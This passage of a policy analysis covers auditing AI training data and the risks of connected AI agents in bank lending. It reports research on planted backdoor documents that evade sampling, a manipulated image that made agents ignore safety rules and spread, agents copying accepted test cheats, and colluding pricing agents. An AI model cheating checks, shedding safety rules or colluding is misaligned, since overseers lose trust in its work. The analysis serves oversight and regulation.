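An inspector can compare a summary with the contracts, download logs and licences behind it. This requires access to the developer's files and staff, and it works best when somebody else holds a matching record. For the bank's scoring model, an inspector could ask the 12 banks how many loan files they exported and compare the total with the supplier's 28,000. If training logs show that a model processed 300 billion different tokens but the data records add up to 200 billion, the developer must explain the difference. Inspection fails when the developer has left a data set out of every record, or has forged records that nobody outside can contradict. Employees may know about such cases, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

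China has gone furthest in specifying what an inspector should look at. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require developers to use data from lawful sources, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to show this (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025; in effect since 1 November 2025). A company that collects data itself must keep records of the collection and respect websites' instructions not to crawl them. A company that buys data needs a valid contract and may not use the data unless the seller provides evidence about its source, quality and safety. Training on what users type requires a record of their permission.

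An appendix suggests that the assessor examine at least 10% of the open-source data sets and at least 10% of the purchase records. For data that the company collected itself, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items at random and looks for a collection record for each. The assessor then checks 100 of those items for material whose owner had forbidden collection. A single failure makes the company non-compliant. Even if all 1,000 items have records, the 3/n rule from earlier means that up to about 0.3% of the whole collection might not, which would be 30,000 documents in a set of 10 million. If none of the 100 items contains forbidden material, up to about 3% of the collection still might.

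According to Digital Policy Alert, a companion standard goes further and requires source details for every item of data. For AI-generated fine-tuning data, the details should include the version of the model that generated it.

### Sampling the data

Sampling adds to records of where data came from by showing what the data contains. Under the Chinese standard, a company must sample each source, such as a website or a data seller, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. The appendix adds two checks on the data after filtering. People inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

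The list of unacceptable content has 29 entries, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, age discrimination and copyright infringement. Regulators elsewhere would not want to copy the whole list, but they could use the same sampling method with their own list.

A sample of 4,000 items measures a common problem well. If 160 of them, or 4%, are bad, the standard error is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000, or about 0.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the data set hardly matters, and 4,000 items would be enough for a million documents or a billion. If a test required at least 96% of the sample to be good, a data set with 5% bad content would pass only about 1 time in 500.

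Random sampling works less well for finding rare items. If an attacker has planted 250 documents among 10 million, each random pick has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being one of them. The chance that a sample of 4,000 includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000)^4,000, or about 10%. If the 250 are among a billion documents, the chance falls to about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one, an assessor would have to read about 120,000 of the 10 million documents, or about 12 million of the billion. The assessor would also have to recognise the document as planted.

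Scanning 10% of the data by software may not solve this. A tenth of 10 million documents would include about 25 of the planted ones, but keyword lists and classifiers look for known kinds of bad content, and a strange phrase followed by gibberish may match none of them. Even if the software caught all 25, they would be 0.0025% of the million documents scanned, and the data would still pass the 98% test. The test measures the share of bad content, but the attacks in the poisoning experiments depended on the number of planted documents. The Chinese standard separately requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which addresses the right problem, though such inspections are far from reliable.

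Sampling can therefore show that a data set contains no more than a certain share of some recognisable kind of content, but it cannot rule out rare items. If a regulator knows exactly what it is looking for, it can have the developer search all the data instead. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported about 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion images on the web. A random sample of 4,000 would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including one. The researchers found these by using software to pick out suspicious images and comparing them with databases of known abuse material. No such database exists for planted documents that nobody has discovered yet.

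The sample must also come from the data the developer trained on. If the developer chooses the files, it can leave out an embarrassing source, so the assessor should draw the sample from the full list of files and check that list against the training logs.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, of any size | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
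| What they produce | A public summary on a set form | A public summary on 12 topics | Internal records and filtered data |
| Main thresholds | Name public data sets above 3% of their type and the top 10% of crawled domains | None | At most 5% bad content per source; 96% acceptable among 4,000 items read by people; 98% acceptable in a software scan of 10% |
| What an official can check | Whether the form is complete and correct, but not individual works | Whether the summary covers the topics | Contracts, logs, permissions and samples of the data |
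| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Whatever other state law provides | None in the standard itself, which supports the registration of services |

China's regime calls for the strongest evidence of the three but publishes the least. GB/T standards are formally recommendations, and the sampling figures of 96% and 98% come from a reference appendix. The standard's translators at Georgetown University also write in their introduction that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

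### Testing the model for traces of a text

Someone without access to the training data can sometimes find evidence of what it contained by testing the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a passage that was in its training data. A membership inference test compares the probabilities for a suspected text with those for similar texts that cannot have been in the data. The tester needs access to these probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and good comparison texts, which are hard to find. If the comparison texts are all newer than the suspected one, the model may assign them lower probabilities only because they discuss more recent events.

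In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues ran several such tests on open models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. The models were trained on an enormous number of texts, most of them only about once, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it.

Even a much better test could mislead a court. Suppose a test flags half of the articles a model was trained on and 5% of those it wasn't. A publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. The test would flag about 50 of the used articles and 45 of the other 900, so nearly half of the flagged articles would be false alarms. The total of 95 would still be evidence that the developer used some of the publisher's articles, because the test would flag only about 50 if it had used none. Such tests are better at showing that a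 developer used material from a collection than that it used a particular article.

A publisher that plans ahead can get better evidence by hiding a random string of characters in its pages. The publisher can later measure how predictable that string is to the model, and do the same for 999 strings generated in the same way but never published. If the model was not trained on the hidden string, the chance that this string would rank as the most predictable is 1 in 1,000. However, the string usually has to appear many times in the training data for this test to work, and a developer that removes duplicates may delete most of the copies.

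The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it repeats a long passage word for word. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI after its models had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. But a model may have learned a passage from a licensed copy or from a page that quoted it, so repetition does not show where the developer got it. A model's failure to repeat a text proves very little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and developers can block such outputs. None of these tests would help an auditor who is looking for planted documents without knowing what they contain.

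### Cryptographic commitments and proofs of training

A developer can make it harder to change its account of its training data later by depositing a code with the regulator before training. It calculates a hash of every data file and combines the hashes into this single code, which reveals nothing about the data. If a dispute arises, the developer can show one file and prove that it was among those hashed, without showing the rest. This takes little computation, but the developer has to do it before training, because a code deposited after a complaint would show only what the developer had in its files by then. Even an early deposit doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files, or that it used no others.

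Proof of training is meant to let an auditor check a developer's account of how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and the settings. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next one. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed such a method in 2023. The auditor needs the data, the saved models and suitable hardware, or a trusted facility that holds them. Small differences are normal because chips running many calculations at once don't always round numbers the same way. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

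Repeating only part of the training brings back the sampling problem. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 intervals and secretly adds data in one of them. An auditor who repeats ten random intervals uses about 1% of the original computing power and has a 1% chance of picking the right one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 950. If the developer had spread the extra data over half the run, ten random intervals would almost certainly include some of it. The method is therefore much better at detecting large undeclared data sets than small ones.

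The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it had done every step correctly, without revealing the data or the model. But these proofs take a long time to compute. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Leading language models are thousands of times larger and train for many steps, so for now a regulator could require such proofs only for small models.

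Even a perfect proof would not show where the files came from, and neither would the platform records proposed in *AIBoMGen*. A drafter should therefore combine proofs with inspection of contracts and download logs. It seems worthwhile to require developers to deposit a hash now, even if nobody will check it for years.

### Secrecy, speech, privacy and cost

Developers compete partly through their choice of data, and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This argument has some force against a detailed public list, but much less against a confidential filing, in which the developer sends the full record to a regulator and publishes only a short summary. The Commission's template already varies the detail required by source, requiring the least about licensed data and never the exact mix. Confidential filing would do little for publishers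 such as Like Company unless the regulator could tell them whether a developer had used pages from their websites. The Commission now recommends that developers answer such questions themselves, and a legislature could require it.

Confidential filing would also reduce the free-speech problem in the United States, because the developer would have to tell the public less. Some of the problem would remain, because the state would still compel the company to provide information. California argues that the summaries it requires are factual statements about a product, which a state can require more easily than opinions. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that large technology companies control what the public knows about these systems and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. A list of fixed, factual questions would probably be safer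 in court than an open-ended one, and it would answer the judge's question about where the state's power ends.

Privacy law can prevent auditors from checking data later, because it generally requires a company to delete personal information, such as the salaries and debts in the bank's loan files, once the company no longer needs it. The supplier could delete the contents but keep the hashes and export records, which would preserve evidence of where the data came from but not of what was in it. A rule should require the supplier to keep the files under restricted access for a set period and to let auditors read samples, with names removed, on the supplier's premises.

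How hard it is for developers to disclose their training data depends heavily on the level of detail required. California's legislature has also considered AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. The objection is strong because copyright arises automatically and no register covers every web page. A list of data sets and websites is far easier to produce, because the developer's own software can generate it.

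The EU's experience suggests that small developers can summarize their training data. In the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, the small firm Pleias and the Swiss Apertus project earn some of the highest grades, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly get Cs and Ds. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the larger companies, because small open projects often use public data sets and have fewer secrets to protect. But it suggests that secrecy explains more of the poor results than cost does. Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a cheap fine-tuned model too. It would be better to require a basic record from every developer and reserve audits, large samples and repeated training for models that many people use or that could do serious harm.

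### When the data is unlawful or unsafe

Problems in training data are easiest to fix before training. The Chinese standard has a useful rule for data that people have labelled. If a check finds inaccurate labels, the company must relabel that batch, and if the check finds illegal content, the company must discard the batch. Deleting data after a model has been trained on it does not change the model. LAION withdrew its index after the Stanford findings and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but it could not recall the copies that others had downloaded or correct the models they had already trained.

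US regulators have therefore ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, and ordered it to delete the images involved and any algorithms developed from them.

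These orders take away the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do. But they concerned specialised systems that a company could survive losing. Destroying a leading language model would be far more expensive and would disrupt everyone who had built products on it, so a court would probably hesitate to order it over a small part of the training data. The order would also have to deal with copies of the model and models derived from it. If Larch, the base model in the bank's example, had to be destroyed, the regulator would need to decide whether the scoring model should be destroyed too, and what to do about models trained on Larch's output. It could find these models only through records of what each one was built from.

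Retraining is a more proportionate remedy when the bad data is easy to separate. If one of the 12 banks had no right to share its files, the supplier could remove them and fine-tune Larch again on the rest, which would be fairly cheap. For a large model, the cost depends on when the data entered training. A developer that saved copies during training can restart from the last copy saved before the bad batch. If the batch entered 80% of the way through, the developer would have to repeat only the last fifth of the run. Without saved copies and dated records, it would have to start over.

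Developers may offer to make the model "unlearn" the data by adjusting its weights, which is much cheaper than retraining. *Deep Ignorance* found that a safeguard added after training soon failed under further training, so regulators should treat such offers with caution. A regulator might accept unlearning for a person's private details if tests show that the model no longer reveals them. It should insist on retraining before release if the model contains hazardous knowledge and anyone will be able to download its weights.

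## Finding risks that arise from connected AI systems

Even if a supplier documents its training data honestly and filters out everything hazardous, its model may contribute to a harm once a bank connects it to other systems. To find such harms in advance, an assessor has to work out which systems affect one another, and how strongly. Some of the most useful ideas for this come from the study of industrial accidents, particularly the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow.

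### Tight coupling and complex interaction

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there, three of which had failed before and one of which was a new safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

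Perrow distinguishes two properties of such systems, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, failures in different parts can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening but nobody can isolate the damage. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow thought that such systems will eventually have accidents that no amount of care can prevent, which he called normal accidents.

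Tight coupling is therefore narrower than coupling, which covers any link between components. The bank's agents work in a fixed order, so their interaction is fairly simple, and a loan officer could trace a misread salary from one agent to the next. The interaction becomes more complex if the agents share a model or a memory. The coupling is tight if the decision agent sends out refusals within seconds, and looser if refusals wait a day in a queue where an officer can stop them. For each link, an assessor can ask whether anyone would understand an error that passed along it, and how much time they would have to react.

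Most accidents, however, have simpler causes. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, blames bad management for the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which complexity and coupling only made worse. An assessor should likewise rule out an ordinary fault in one agent before attributing a failure to the network.

### Mapping the links

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander want any financial institution that uses groups of agents for important decisions to keep a graph of the agents' dependencies. The graph would show which agents delegate work or send messages to each other, and which models, data, tools and feedback signals they share. The table lists six kinds of dependency, with a suggested test for each. The assessor should run the tests on an isolated copy of the system.

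| Link | Example at the bank | Where to look | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | The scoring and fraud agents both come from Larch | Lineage records, supplier contracts | Give both agents the same cases and count the errors they share |
| Shared signal | Several lenders buy the same credit score | Data contracts, input logs | Change the signal and count the decisions that change |
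| Messages | Later agents rely on the intake summary | Workflow diagram, message logs | Plant an error in a summary and see which agents repeat it |
| Shared memory | Agents keep notes that other agents read | Storage settings | Plant a false note and see whether it affects later cases |
| Chained permissions | An agent without payment rights instructs one that has them | Access lists, tool settings | Have the first agent request a test payment |
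| Feedback through the environment | Refused applicants apply elsewhere, and the extra searches lower the credit scores that the agent reads | Data on what happens after a decision | Simulate several rounds with and without the feedback |

Messages, memory and permissions usually leave evidence inside the bank, but the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links, while 20 have 380. The assessor can save work by starting from a serious outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, and tracing back every path that could lead to it. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss a path that runs through two agents.

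Shared memory can help agents coordinate, which is easy to overlook because such memory looks like mere storage. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), the researcher Andrea Baronchelli discusses a group of agents that organised itself without a leader inside an evaluation environment. A shared message board let all of them use what any one had discovered. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports similar teamwork in the attack on Hugging Face, where roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents divided the tasks among themselves.

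The bank cannot see every link on its own. It may know that its scoring agent comes from Larch, but not that its competitors' agents do too. A regulator could find this out by asking every lender which base model and version it uses, and for how many decisions.

### A lending rule that passes every check

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues demonstrate non-compositionality with a lending calculation for two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. Lenders know less about one group because its members have short credit histories, or "thin files". Each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and approves the loan if this adjusted score reaches a threshold. The local check requires a component to treat applicants with the same adjusted score alike.

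The paper gives the example in symbols, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose creditworthiness follows a standard normal distribution in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measurement uncertainty is 0.2 for applicants with long credit histories and 0.8 for those with thin files. The penalty is 0.5 times the uncertainty, and the threshold is 0. Ignoring random errors in the estimates, the calculation runs as follows:

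- An applicant with a long history needs a creditworthiness of at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which 46% of the group have.
- An applicant with a thin file needs at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which 34% of the group have.

The approval rate for thin-file applicants is therefore about three-quarters of the rate for other applicants. Every component still passes its check, because applicants with the same adjusted score always get the same decision.

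However, one component alone would produce the same gap, so the example mainly shows that the check is too narrow, rather than any effect of interaction. A regulator could find the problem with an ordinary behavioural test, by having a single bank compare its approval rates for the two groups.

How lenders' systems are connected affects whether rejected applicants can borrow elsewhere. About 12% of the thin-file group have a creditworthiness between 0.1 and 0.4, so they would have got the loan with a longer credit history. These applicants can go to another bank if only one applies the penalty, but they cannot borrow at all if every lender buys the same adjusted score.

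The Santander team also simulated 200 credit components that grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no component failed its local check. But the simulation raised each component's caution by a preset average amount at every step, and the gap grew largely because of that design. The team presents the result as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate for real banks.

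Their classification of these failures is more useful to an assessor than the simulation. The lending gap is a failure of outcomes, in which each component treats people fairly but the combined result is unfair. Agents can also change one another's incentives, react to the same signal, or leak information through shared memory. Permissions that are valid separately can combine to allow a forbidden action. There may also be nobody who can explain or answer for the joint result. Each failure needs a different remedy, so a rule that only requires firms to "manage interaction risks" would give them little guidance.

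Since local checks can miss all of these, somebody has to measure the combined result. The Santander team proposes a score, M₂, that compares the mix of decisions a group of agents produces with the mix the bank expects:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and its highest value is log 2. The score is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the bank expects to approve 60% of applications, refuse 25% and pass 15% to an officer. If the agents approve 50% and pass on 25%, M₂ falls only to about 0.99. The bank would therefore have to set its alarm level from its own past data. It would also have to calculate the score separately for each group of applicants, because M₂ stays at 1 if refusals move from one group to another and the totals don't change.

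In a second simulation, M₂ warned of violations a median of 65 steps in advance, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted forbidden actions. The team had designed the simulated drift to begin among permitted actions, which favoured M₂, and real drift may start elsewhere.

### Shared models and common-cause failure

Connections between lenders' AI systems can increase the share of creditworthy applicants whom every lender rejects, even if each lender's error rate stays the same. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three use one model with the same data, they make the same mistakes and shut out 10%. If a shared judgement settles 30% of cases and the lenders decide the rest independently, they shut out 0.3 × 10%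 + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 3%.

Out of 100,000 creditworthy applicants, 100 would be unable to borrow from any lender if the errors were independent, 10,000 if the lenders shared one model, and about 3,000 in the mixed case. An audit of any single lender would find the same 10% error rate in all three cases. More competition would not solve the problem either, because even with ten lenders, a 30% common cause would still shut out 3% of creditworthy applicants, while independent errors would shut out almost nobody.

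An assessor can estimate the common-cause share by giving two systems the same 1,000 applications with known correct answers. If each system makes 100 errors and the errors are independent, both should fail on about 10 applications. If they both fail on 37, the common-cause share is (37 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 30%. With so few shared errors, chance could move the estimate by more than ten percentage points either way. The applications also have to include the unusual cases where a shared weakness would appear.

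Measurements of real models suggest that their errors are rarely independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't estimate the common-cause share in the lending example.

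The study also gives reason to doubt that requiring different suppliers would do much to prevent shared errors. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than two models from different companies, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues independently found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. All these models are now old, and the trend suggests that newer ones may be even more alike.

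Requiring the bank to run its scoring and fraud agents on different models might therefore achieve little. The regulator could instead limit the errors that the two agents share and let the bank decide how to meet that limit. This would require more testing, but it would not reward the bank for buying two near-identical models under different names.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this exclusion was a mistake.

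Shared models had some advantages too. In a version where each firm filled one post, applicants got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose among several offers, and the firms they turned down hired others. Sending out many applications also gave applicants less of an advantage than when firms used different models. These benefits probably carry over poorly to lending, because a firm whose offer is declined still has a post to fill, while a bank has no fixed number of loans to make and need not lend to the next applicant.

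### Errors and habits that spread

Agents can also pass on errors through the work they exchange. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the decline was even, that is a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which someone testing a single agent might accept. The bank's intake summary would go through fewer steps, and current models presumably lose less, but the bank should still compare the last agent's facts with the original payslip.

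Attackers can use the same channels. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one manipulated image made agents ignore their safety rules and pass the image on to others in simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to spread the image grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if the number of affected agents doubled at every step, the image would reach a million agents in 20 steps.

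The most detailed evidence on spreading misconduct comes from the 17 experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

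When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An unclear standard of success can therefore lead agents to cheat before any of them has influenced another.

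In one experiment, some AI agents copied cheats even after they had been caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

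Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the other agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

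Agents did not always keep cheating when they moved to a new problem. Those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. But a new agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

These results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 80% of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments ran on Luna, including all those in the large networks. Agents in those networks were coupled by both a shared model and shared work, so it is unclear whether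 a mixture of models would have slowed the spread. All the tasks were also programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

They do show that testing an agent alone can be badly misleading. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and states that single-agent tests cannot predict the risks of interaction. That seems too strong, because in many of Vaid's experiments one agent at a time read a record that Vaid had prepared. An assessor could do the same at the bank by showing the decision agent a file of past cases in which another agent had skipped an income check and the system had approved the result. Running the agent with and without this file would show how easily it picks up the habit of skipping the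 check. Whether the habit dies out or takes over a network depends on how many other agents each affected agent influences, so that number matters when deciding which connections to limit.

### When agents have different goals

Errors and bad examples can spread even among agents with the same goal. Other failures depend on each agent's goals, and Hammond and colleagues sort those failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. For example, the bank's fraud agent and scoring agent might each proceed as if the other had confirmed the applicant's employer. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. An applicant's agent might exaggerate his income, leading the bank's agent to demand more and more documents from everyone. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when two lenders' pricing agents both learn to keep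 interest rates high.

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that these types need different remedies. Common standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' incentives, so training each agent to behave well may not prevent them. The paper argues that such misbehaviour is inevitable under certain conditions. Vaid's results with Claude Opus 5.5 are some evidence against this, because that model kept to the rules when it could have gained by cheating, but they come from a coding test, which is very different from a market.

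Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. An assessor can use them as questions about a network:

- Information asymmetries: does one agent know something that another needs, such as an applicant's hidden debts?
- Network effects: could a small change in one agent or link change how the whole group behaves?
- Selection pressures: do careless or aggressive agents win more business?
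- Destabilising dynamics: do agents keep reacting to each other's reactions?
- Commitment and trust: can agents make promises that others can rely on, and could they use the same power to make threats?
- Emergent agency: can the group do something, or pursue a goal, that no member could or would?
- Multi-agent security: could an attacker use one weak agent to reach the others?

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) address the question about selection pressures. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, a lender whose agent takes a day to verify incomes might lose customers to one whose agent approves loans at once. Bariach and Law conclude that well-behaved agents do not guarantee a well-behaved group, and that no real environment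 will contain only well-behaved agents. They want governments and companies to work as seriously on the conditions under which agents interact as on the agents themselves.

This argument from analogy is weaker where the law already punishes the ten boats. A regulator that fined every lender for skipping income checks would remove much of the advantage of skipping them. The argument is stronger when nobody can identify the agents' owners, or when no single owner broke a rule. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. A drafter could address this by giving one body the power to collect data from all the firms involved and order a correction.

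### Redundancy and mutual checking

Connections can also make a system safer. Agents that see each other's work can correct it, and a group can judge better than its members. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), the philosopher Christian List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which an imaginary student always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better than the real students' average. List explains the result by Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority verdict tends to be right more often than any one of them.

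In the lending example, if three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. With a 30% common cause, the vote is right about 95% of the time, so its error rate is still about half that of a single agent. If the three agents are copies of one model that always agree, the vote is right only 90% of the time, and the extra agents add cost without improving accuracy. A ban on connections would therefore often do harm by preventing these gains. A regulator should give a bank credit for a second check to the extent that the bank can show that the check's errors are independent of the first's.

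The way the bank combines the agents' answers also matters. If it refused a loan whenever any of the three objected, it would wrongly refuse 27% of good applicants if the agents' errors were independent, but 10% if the agents were identical. Under this rule, independence helps to catch forgeries but makes wrongful refusals more common. The assessor should first decide which error matters most and then measure how often the whole arrangement makes it.

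An AI checker that resembles the agent it checks may miss that agent's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader. Still, difference alone is not a good reason for the bank to choose a worse model. In the simulated job market, firms did best with the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity.

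Safety devices can cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a 1966 accident at a Michigan reactor in which a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. They consider redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove hazards and unnecessary links. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic in treating accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems as inevitable, because designers can often make such systems simpler and more loosely coupled. Air traffic control, their example, divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

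## Keeping records that explain what a network of agents did

No set of tests will catch every failure that arises from connections between agents, so investigators need an audit trail, a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what took each action and on whose authority. For a single model, a log of inputs and outputs provides much of this record. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives three reasons why such a log is not enough for a group of agents.

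The decision may not be made at a single point. The bank's decision agent issues the refusal, but the intake agent may have caused it several steps earlier by misreading a payslip. The evidence is also scattered across the agents' separate logs, each in its own format, and an agent may discard its instructions and working text when it finishes. Responsibility gets lost as agents delegate tasks, because the agent that assigns a task cannot see how it is done, and the agent that does it may not have been told its purpose.

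Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that a decision should leave behind, such as the logic applied and any human intervention, and assesses which of them different systems produce without extra equipment. Systems with fixed rules produce five, those that mix rules and machine learning produce three, those that combine machine learning with a human reviewer produce one, and groups of agents produce none. These ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on an experiment. But Solozobov convincingly criticises ordinary logs for recording that an agent made a payment while leaving out what entitled it to do so.

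### What to record at each step

Each record should start with the agent's identity and the name of a person responsible for it. Agents that share a login are hard to tell apart. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many of the company's research workloads used the same credential for an internal software store until early July 2026, so the credential alone could not show which agent had acted. The person named must also have the power to change or stop the agent. Otherwise, a bank could name a loan officer who would take the blame for an outcome they had no control over.

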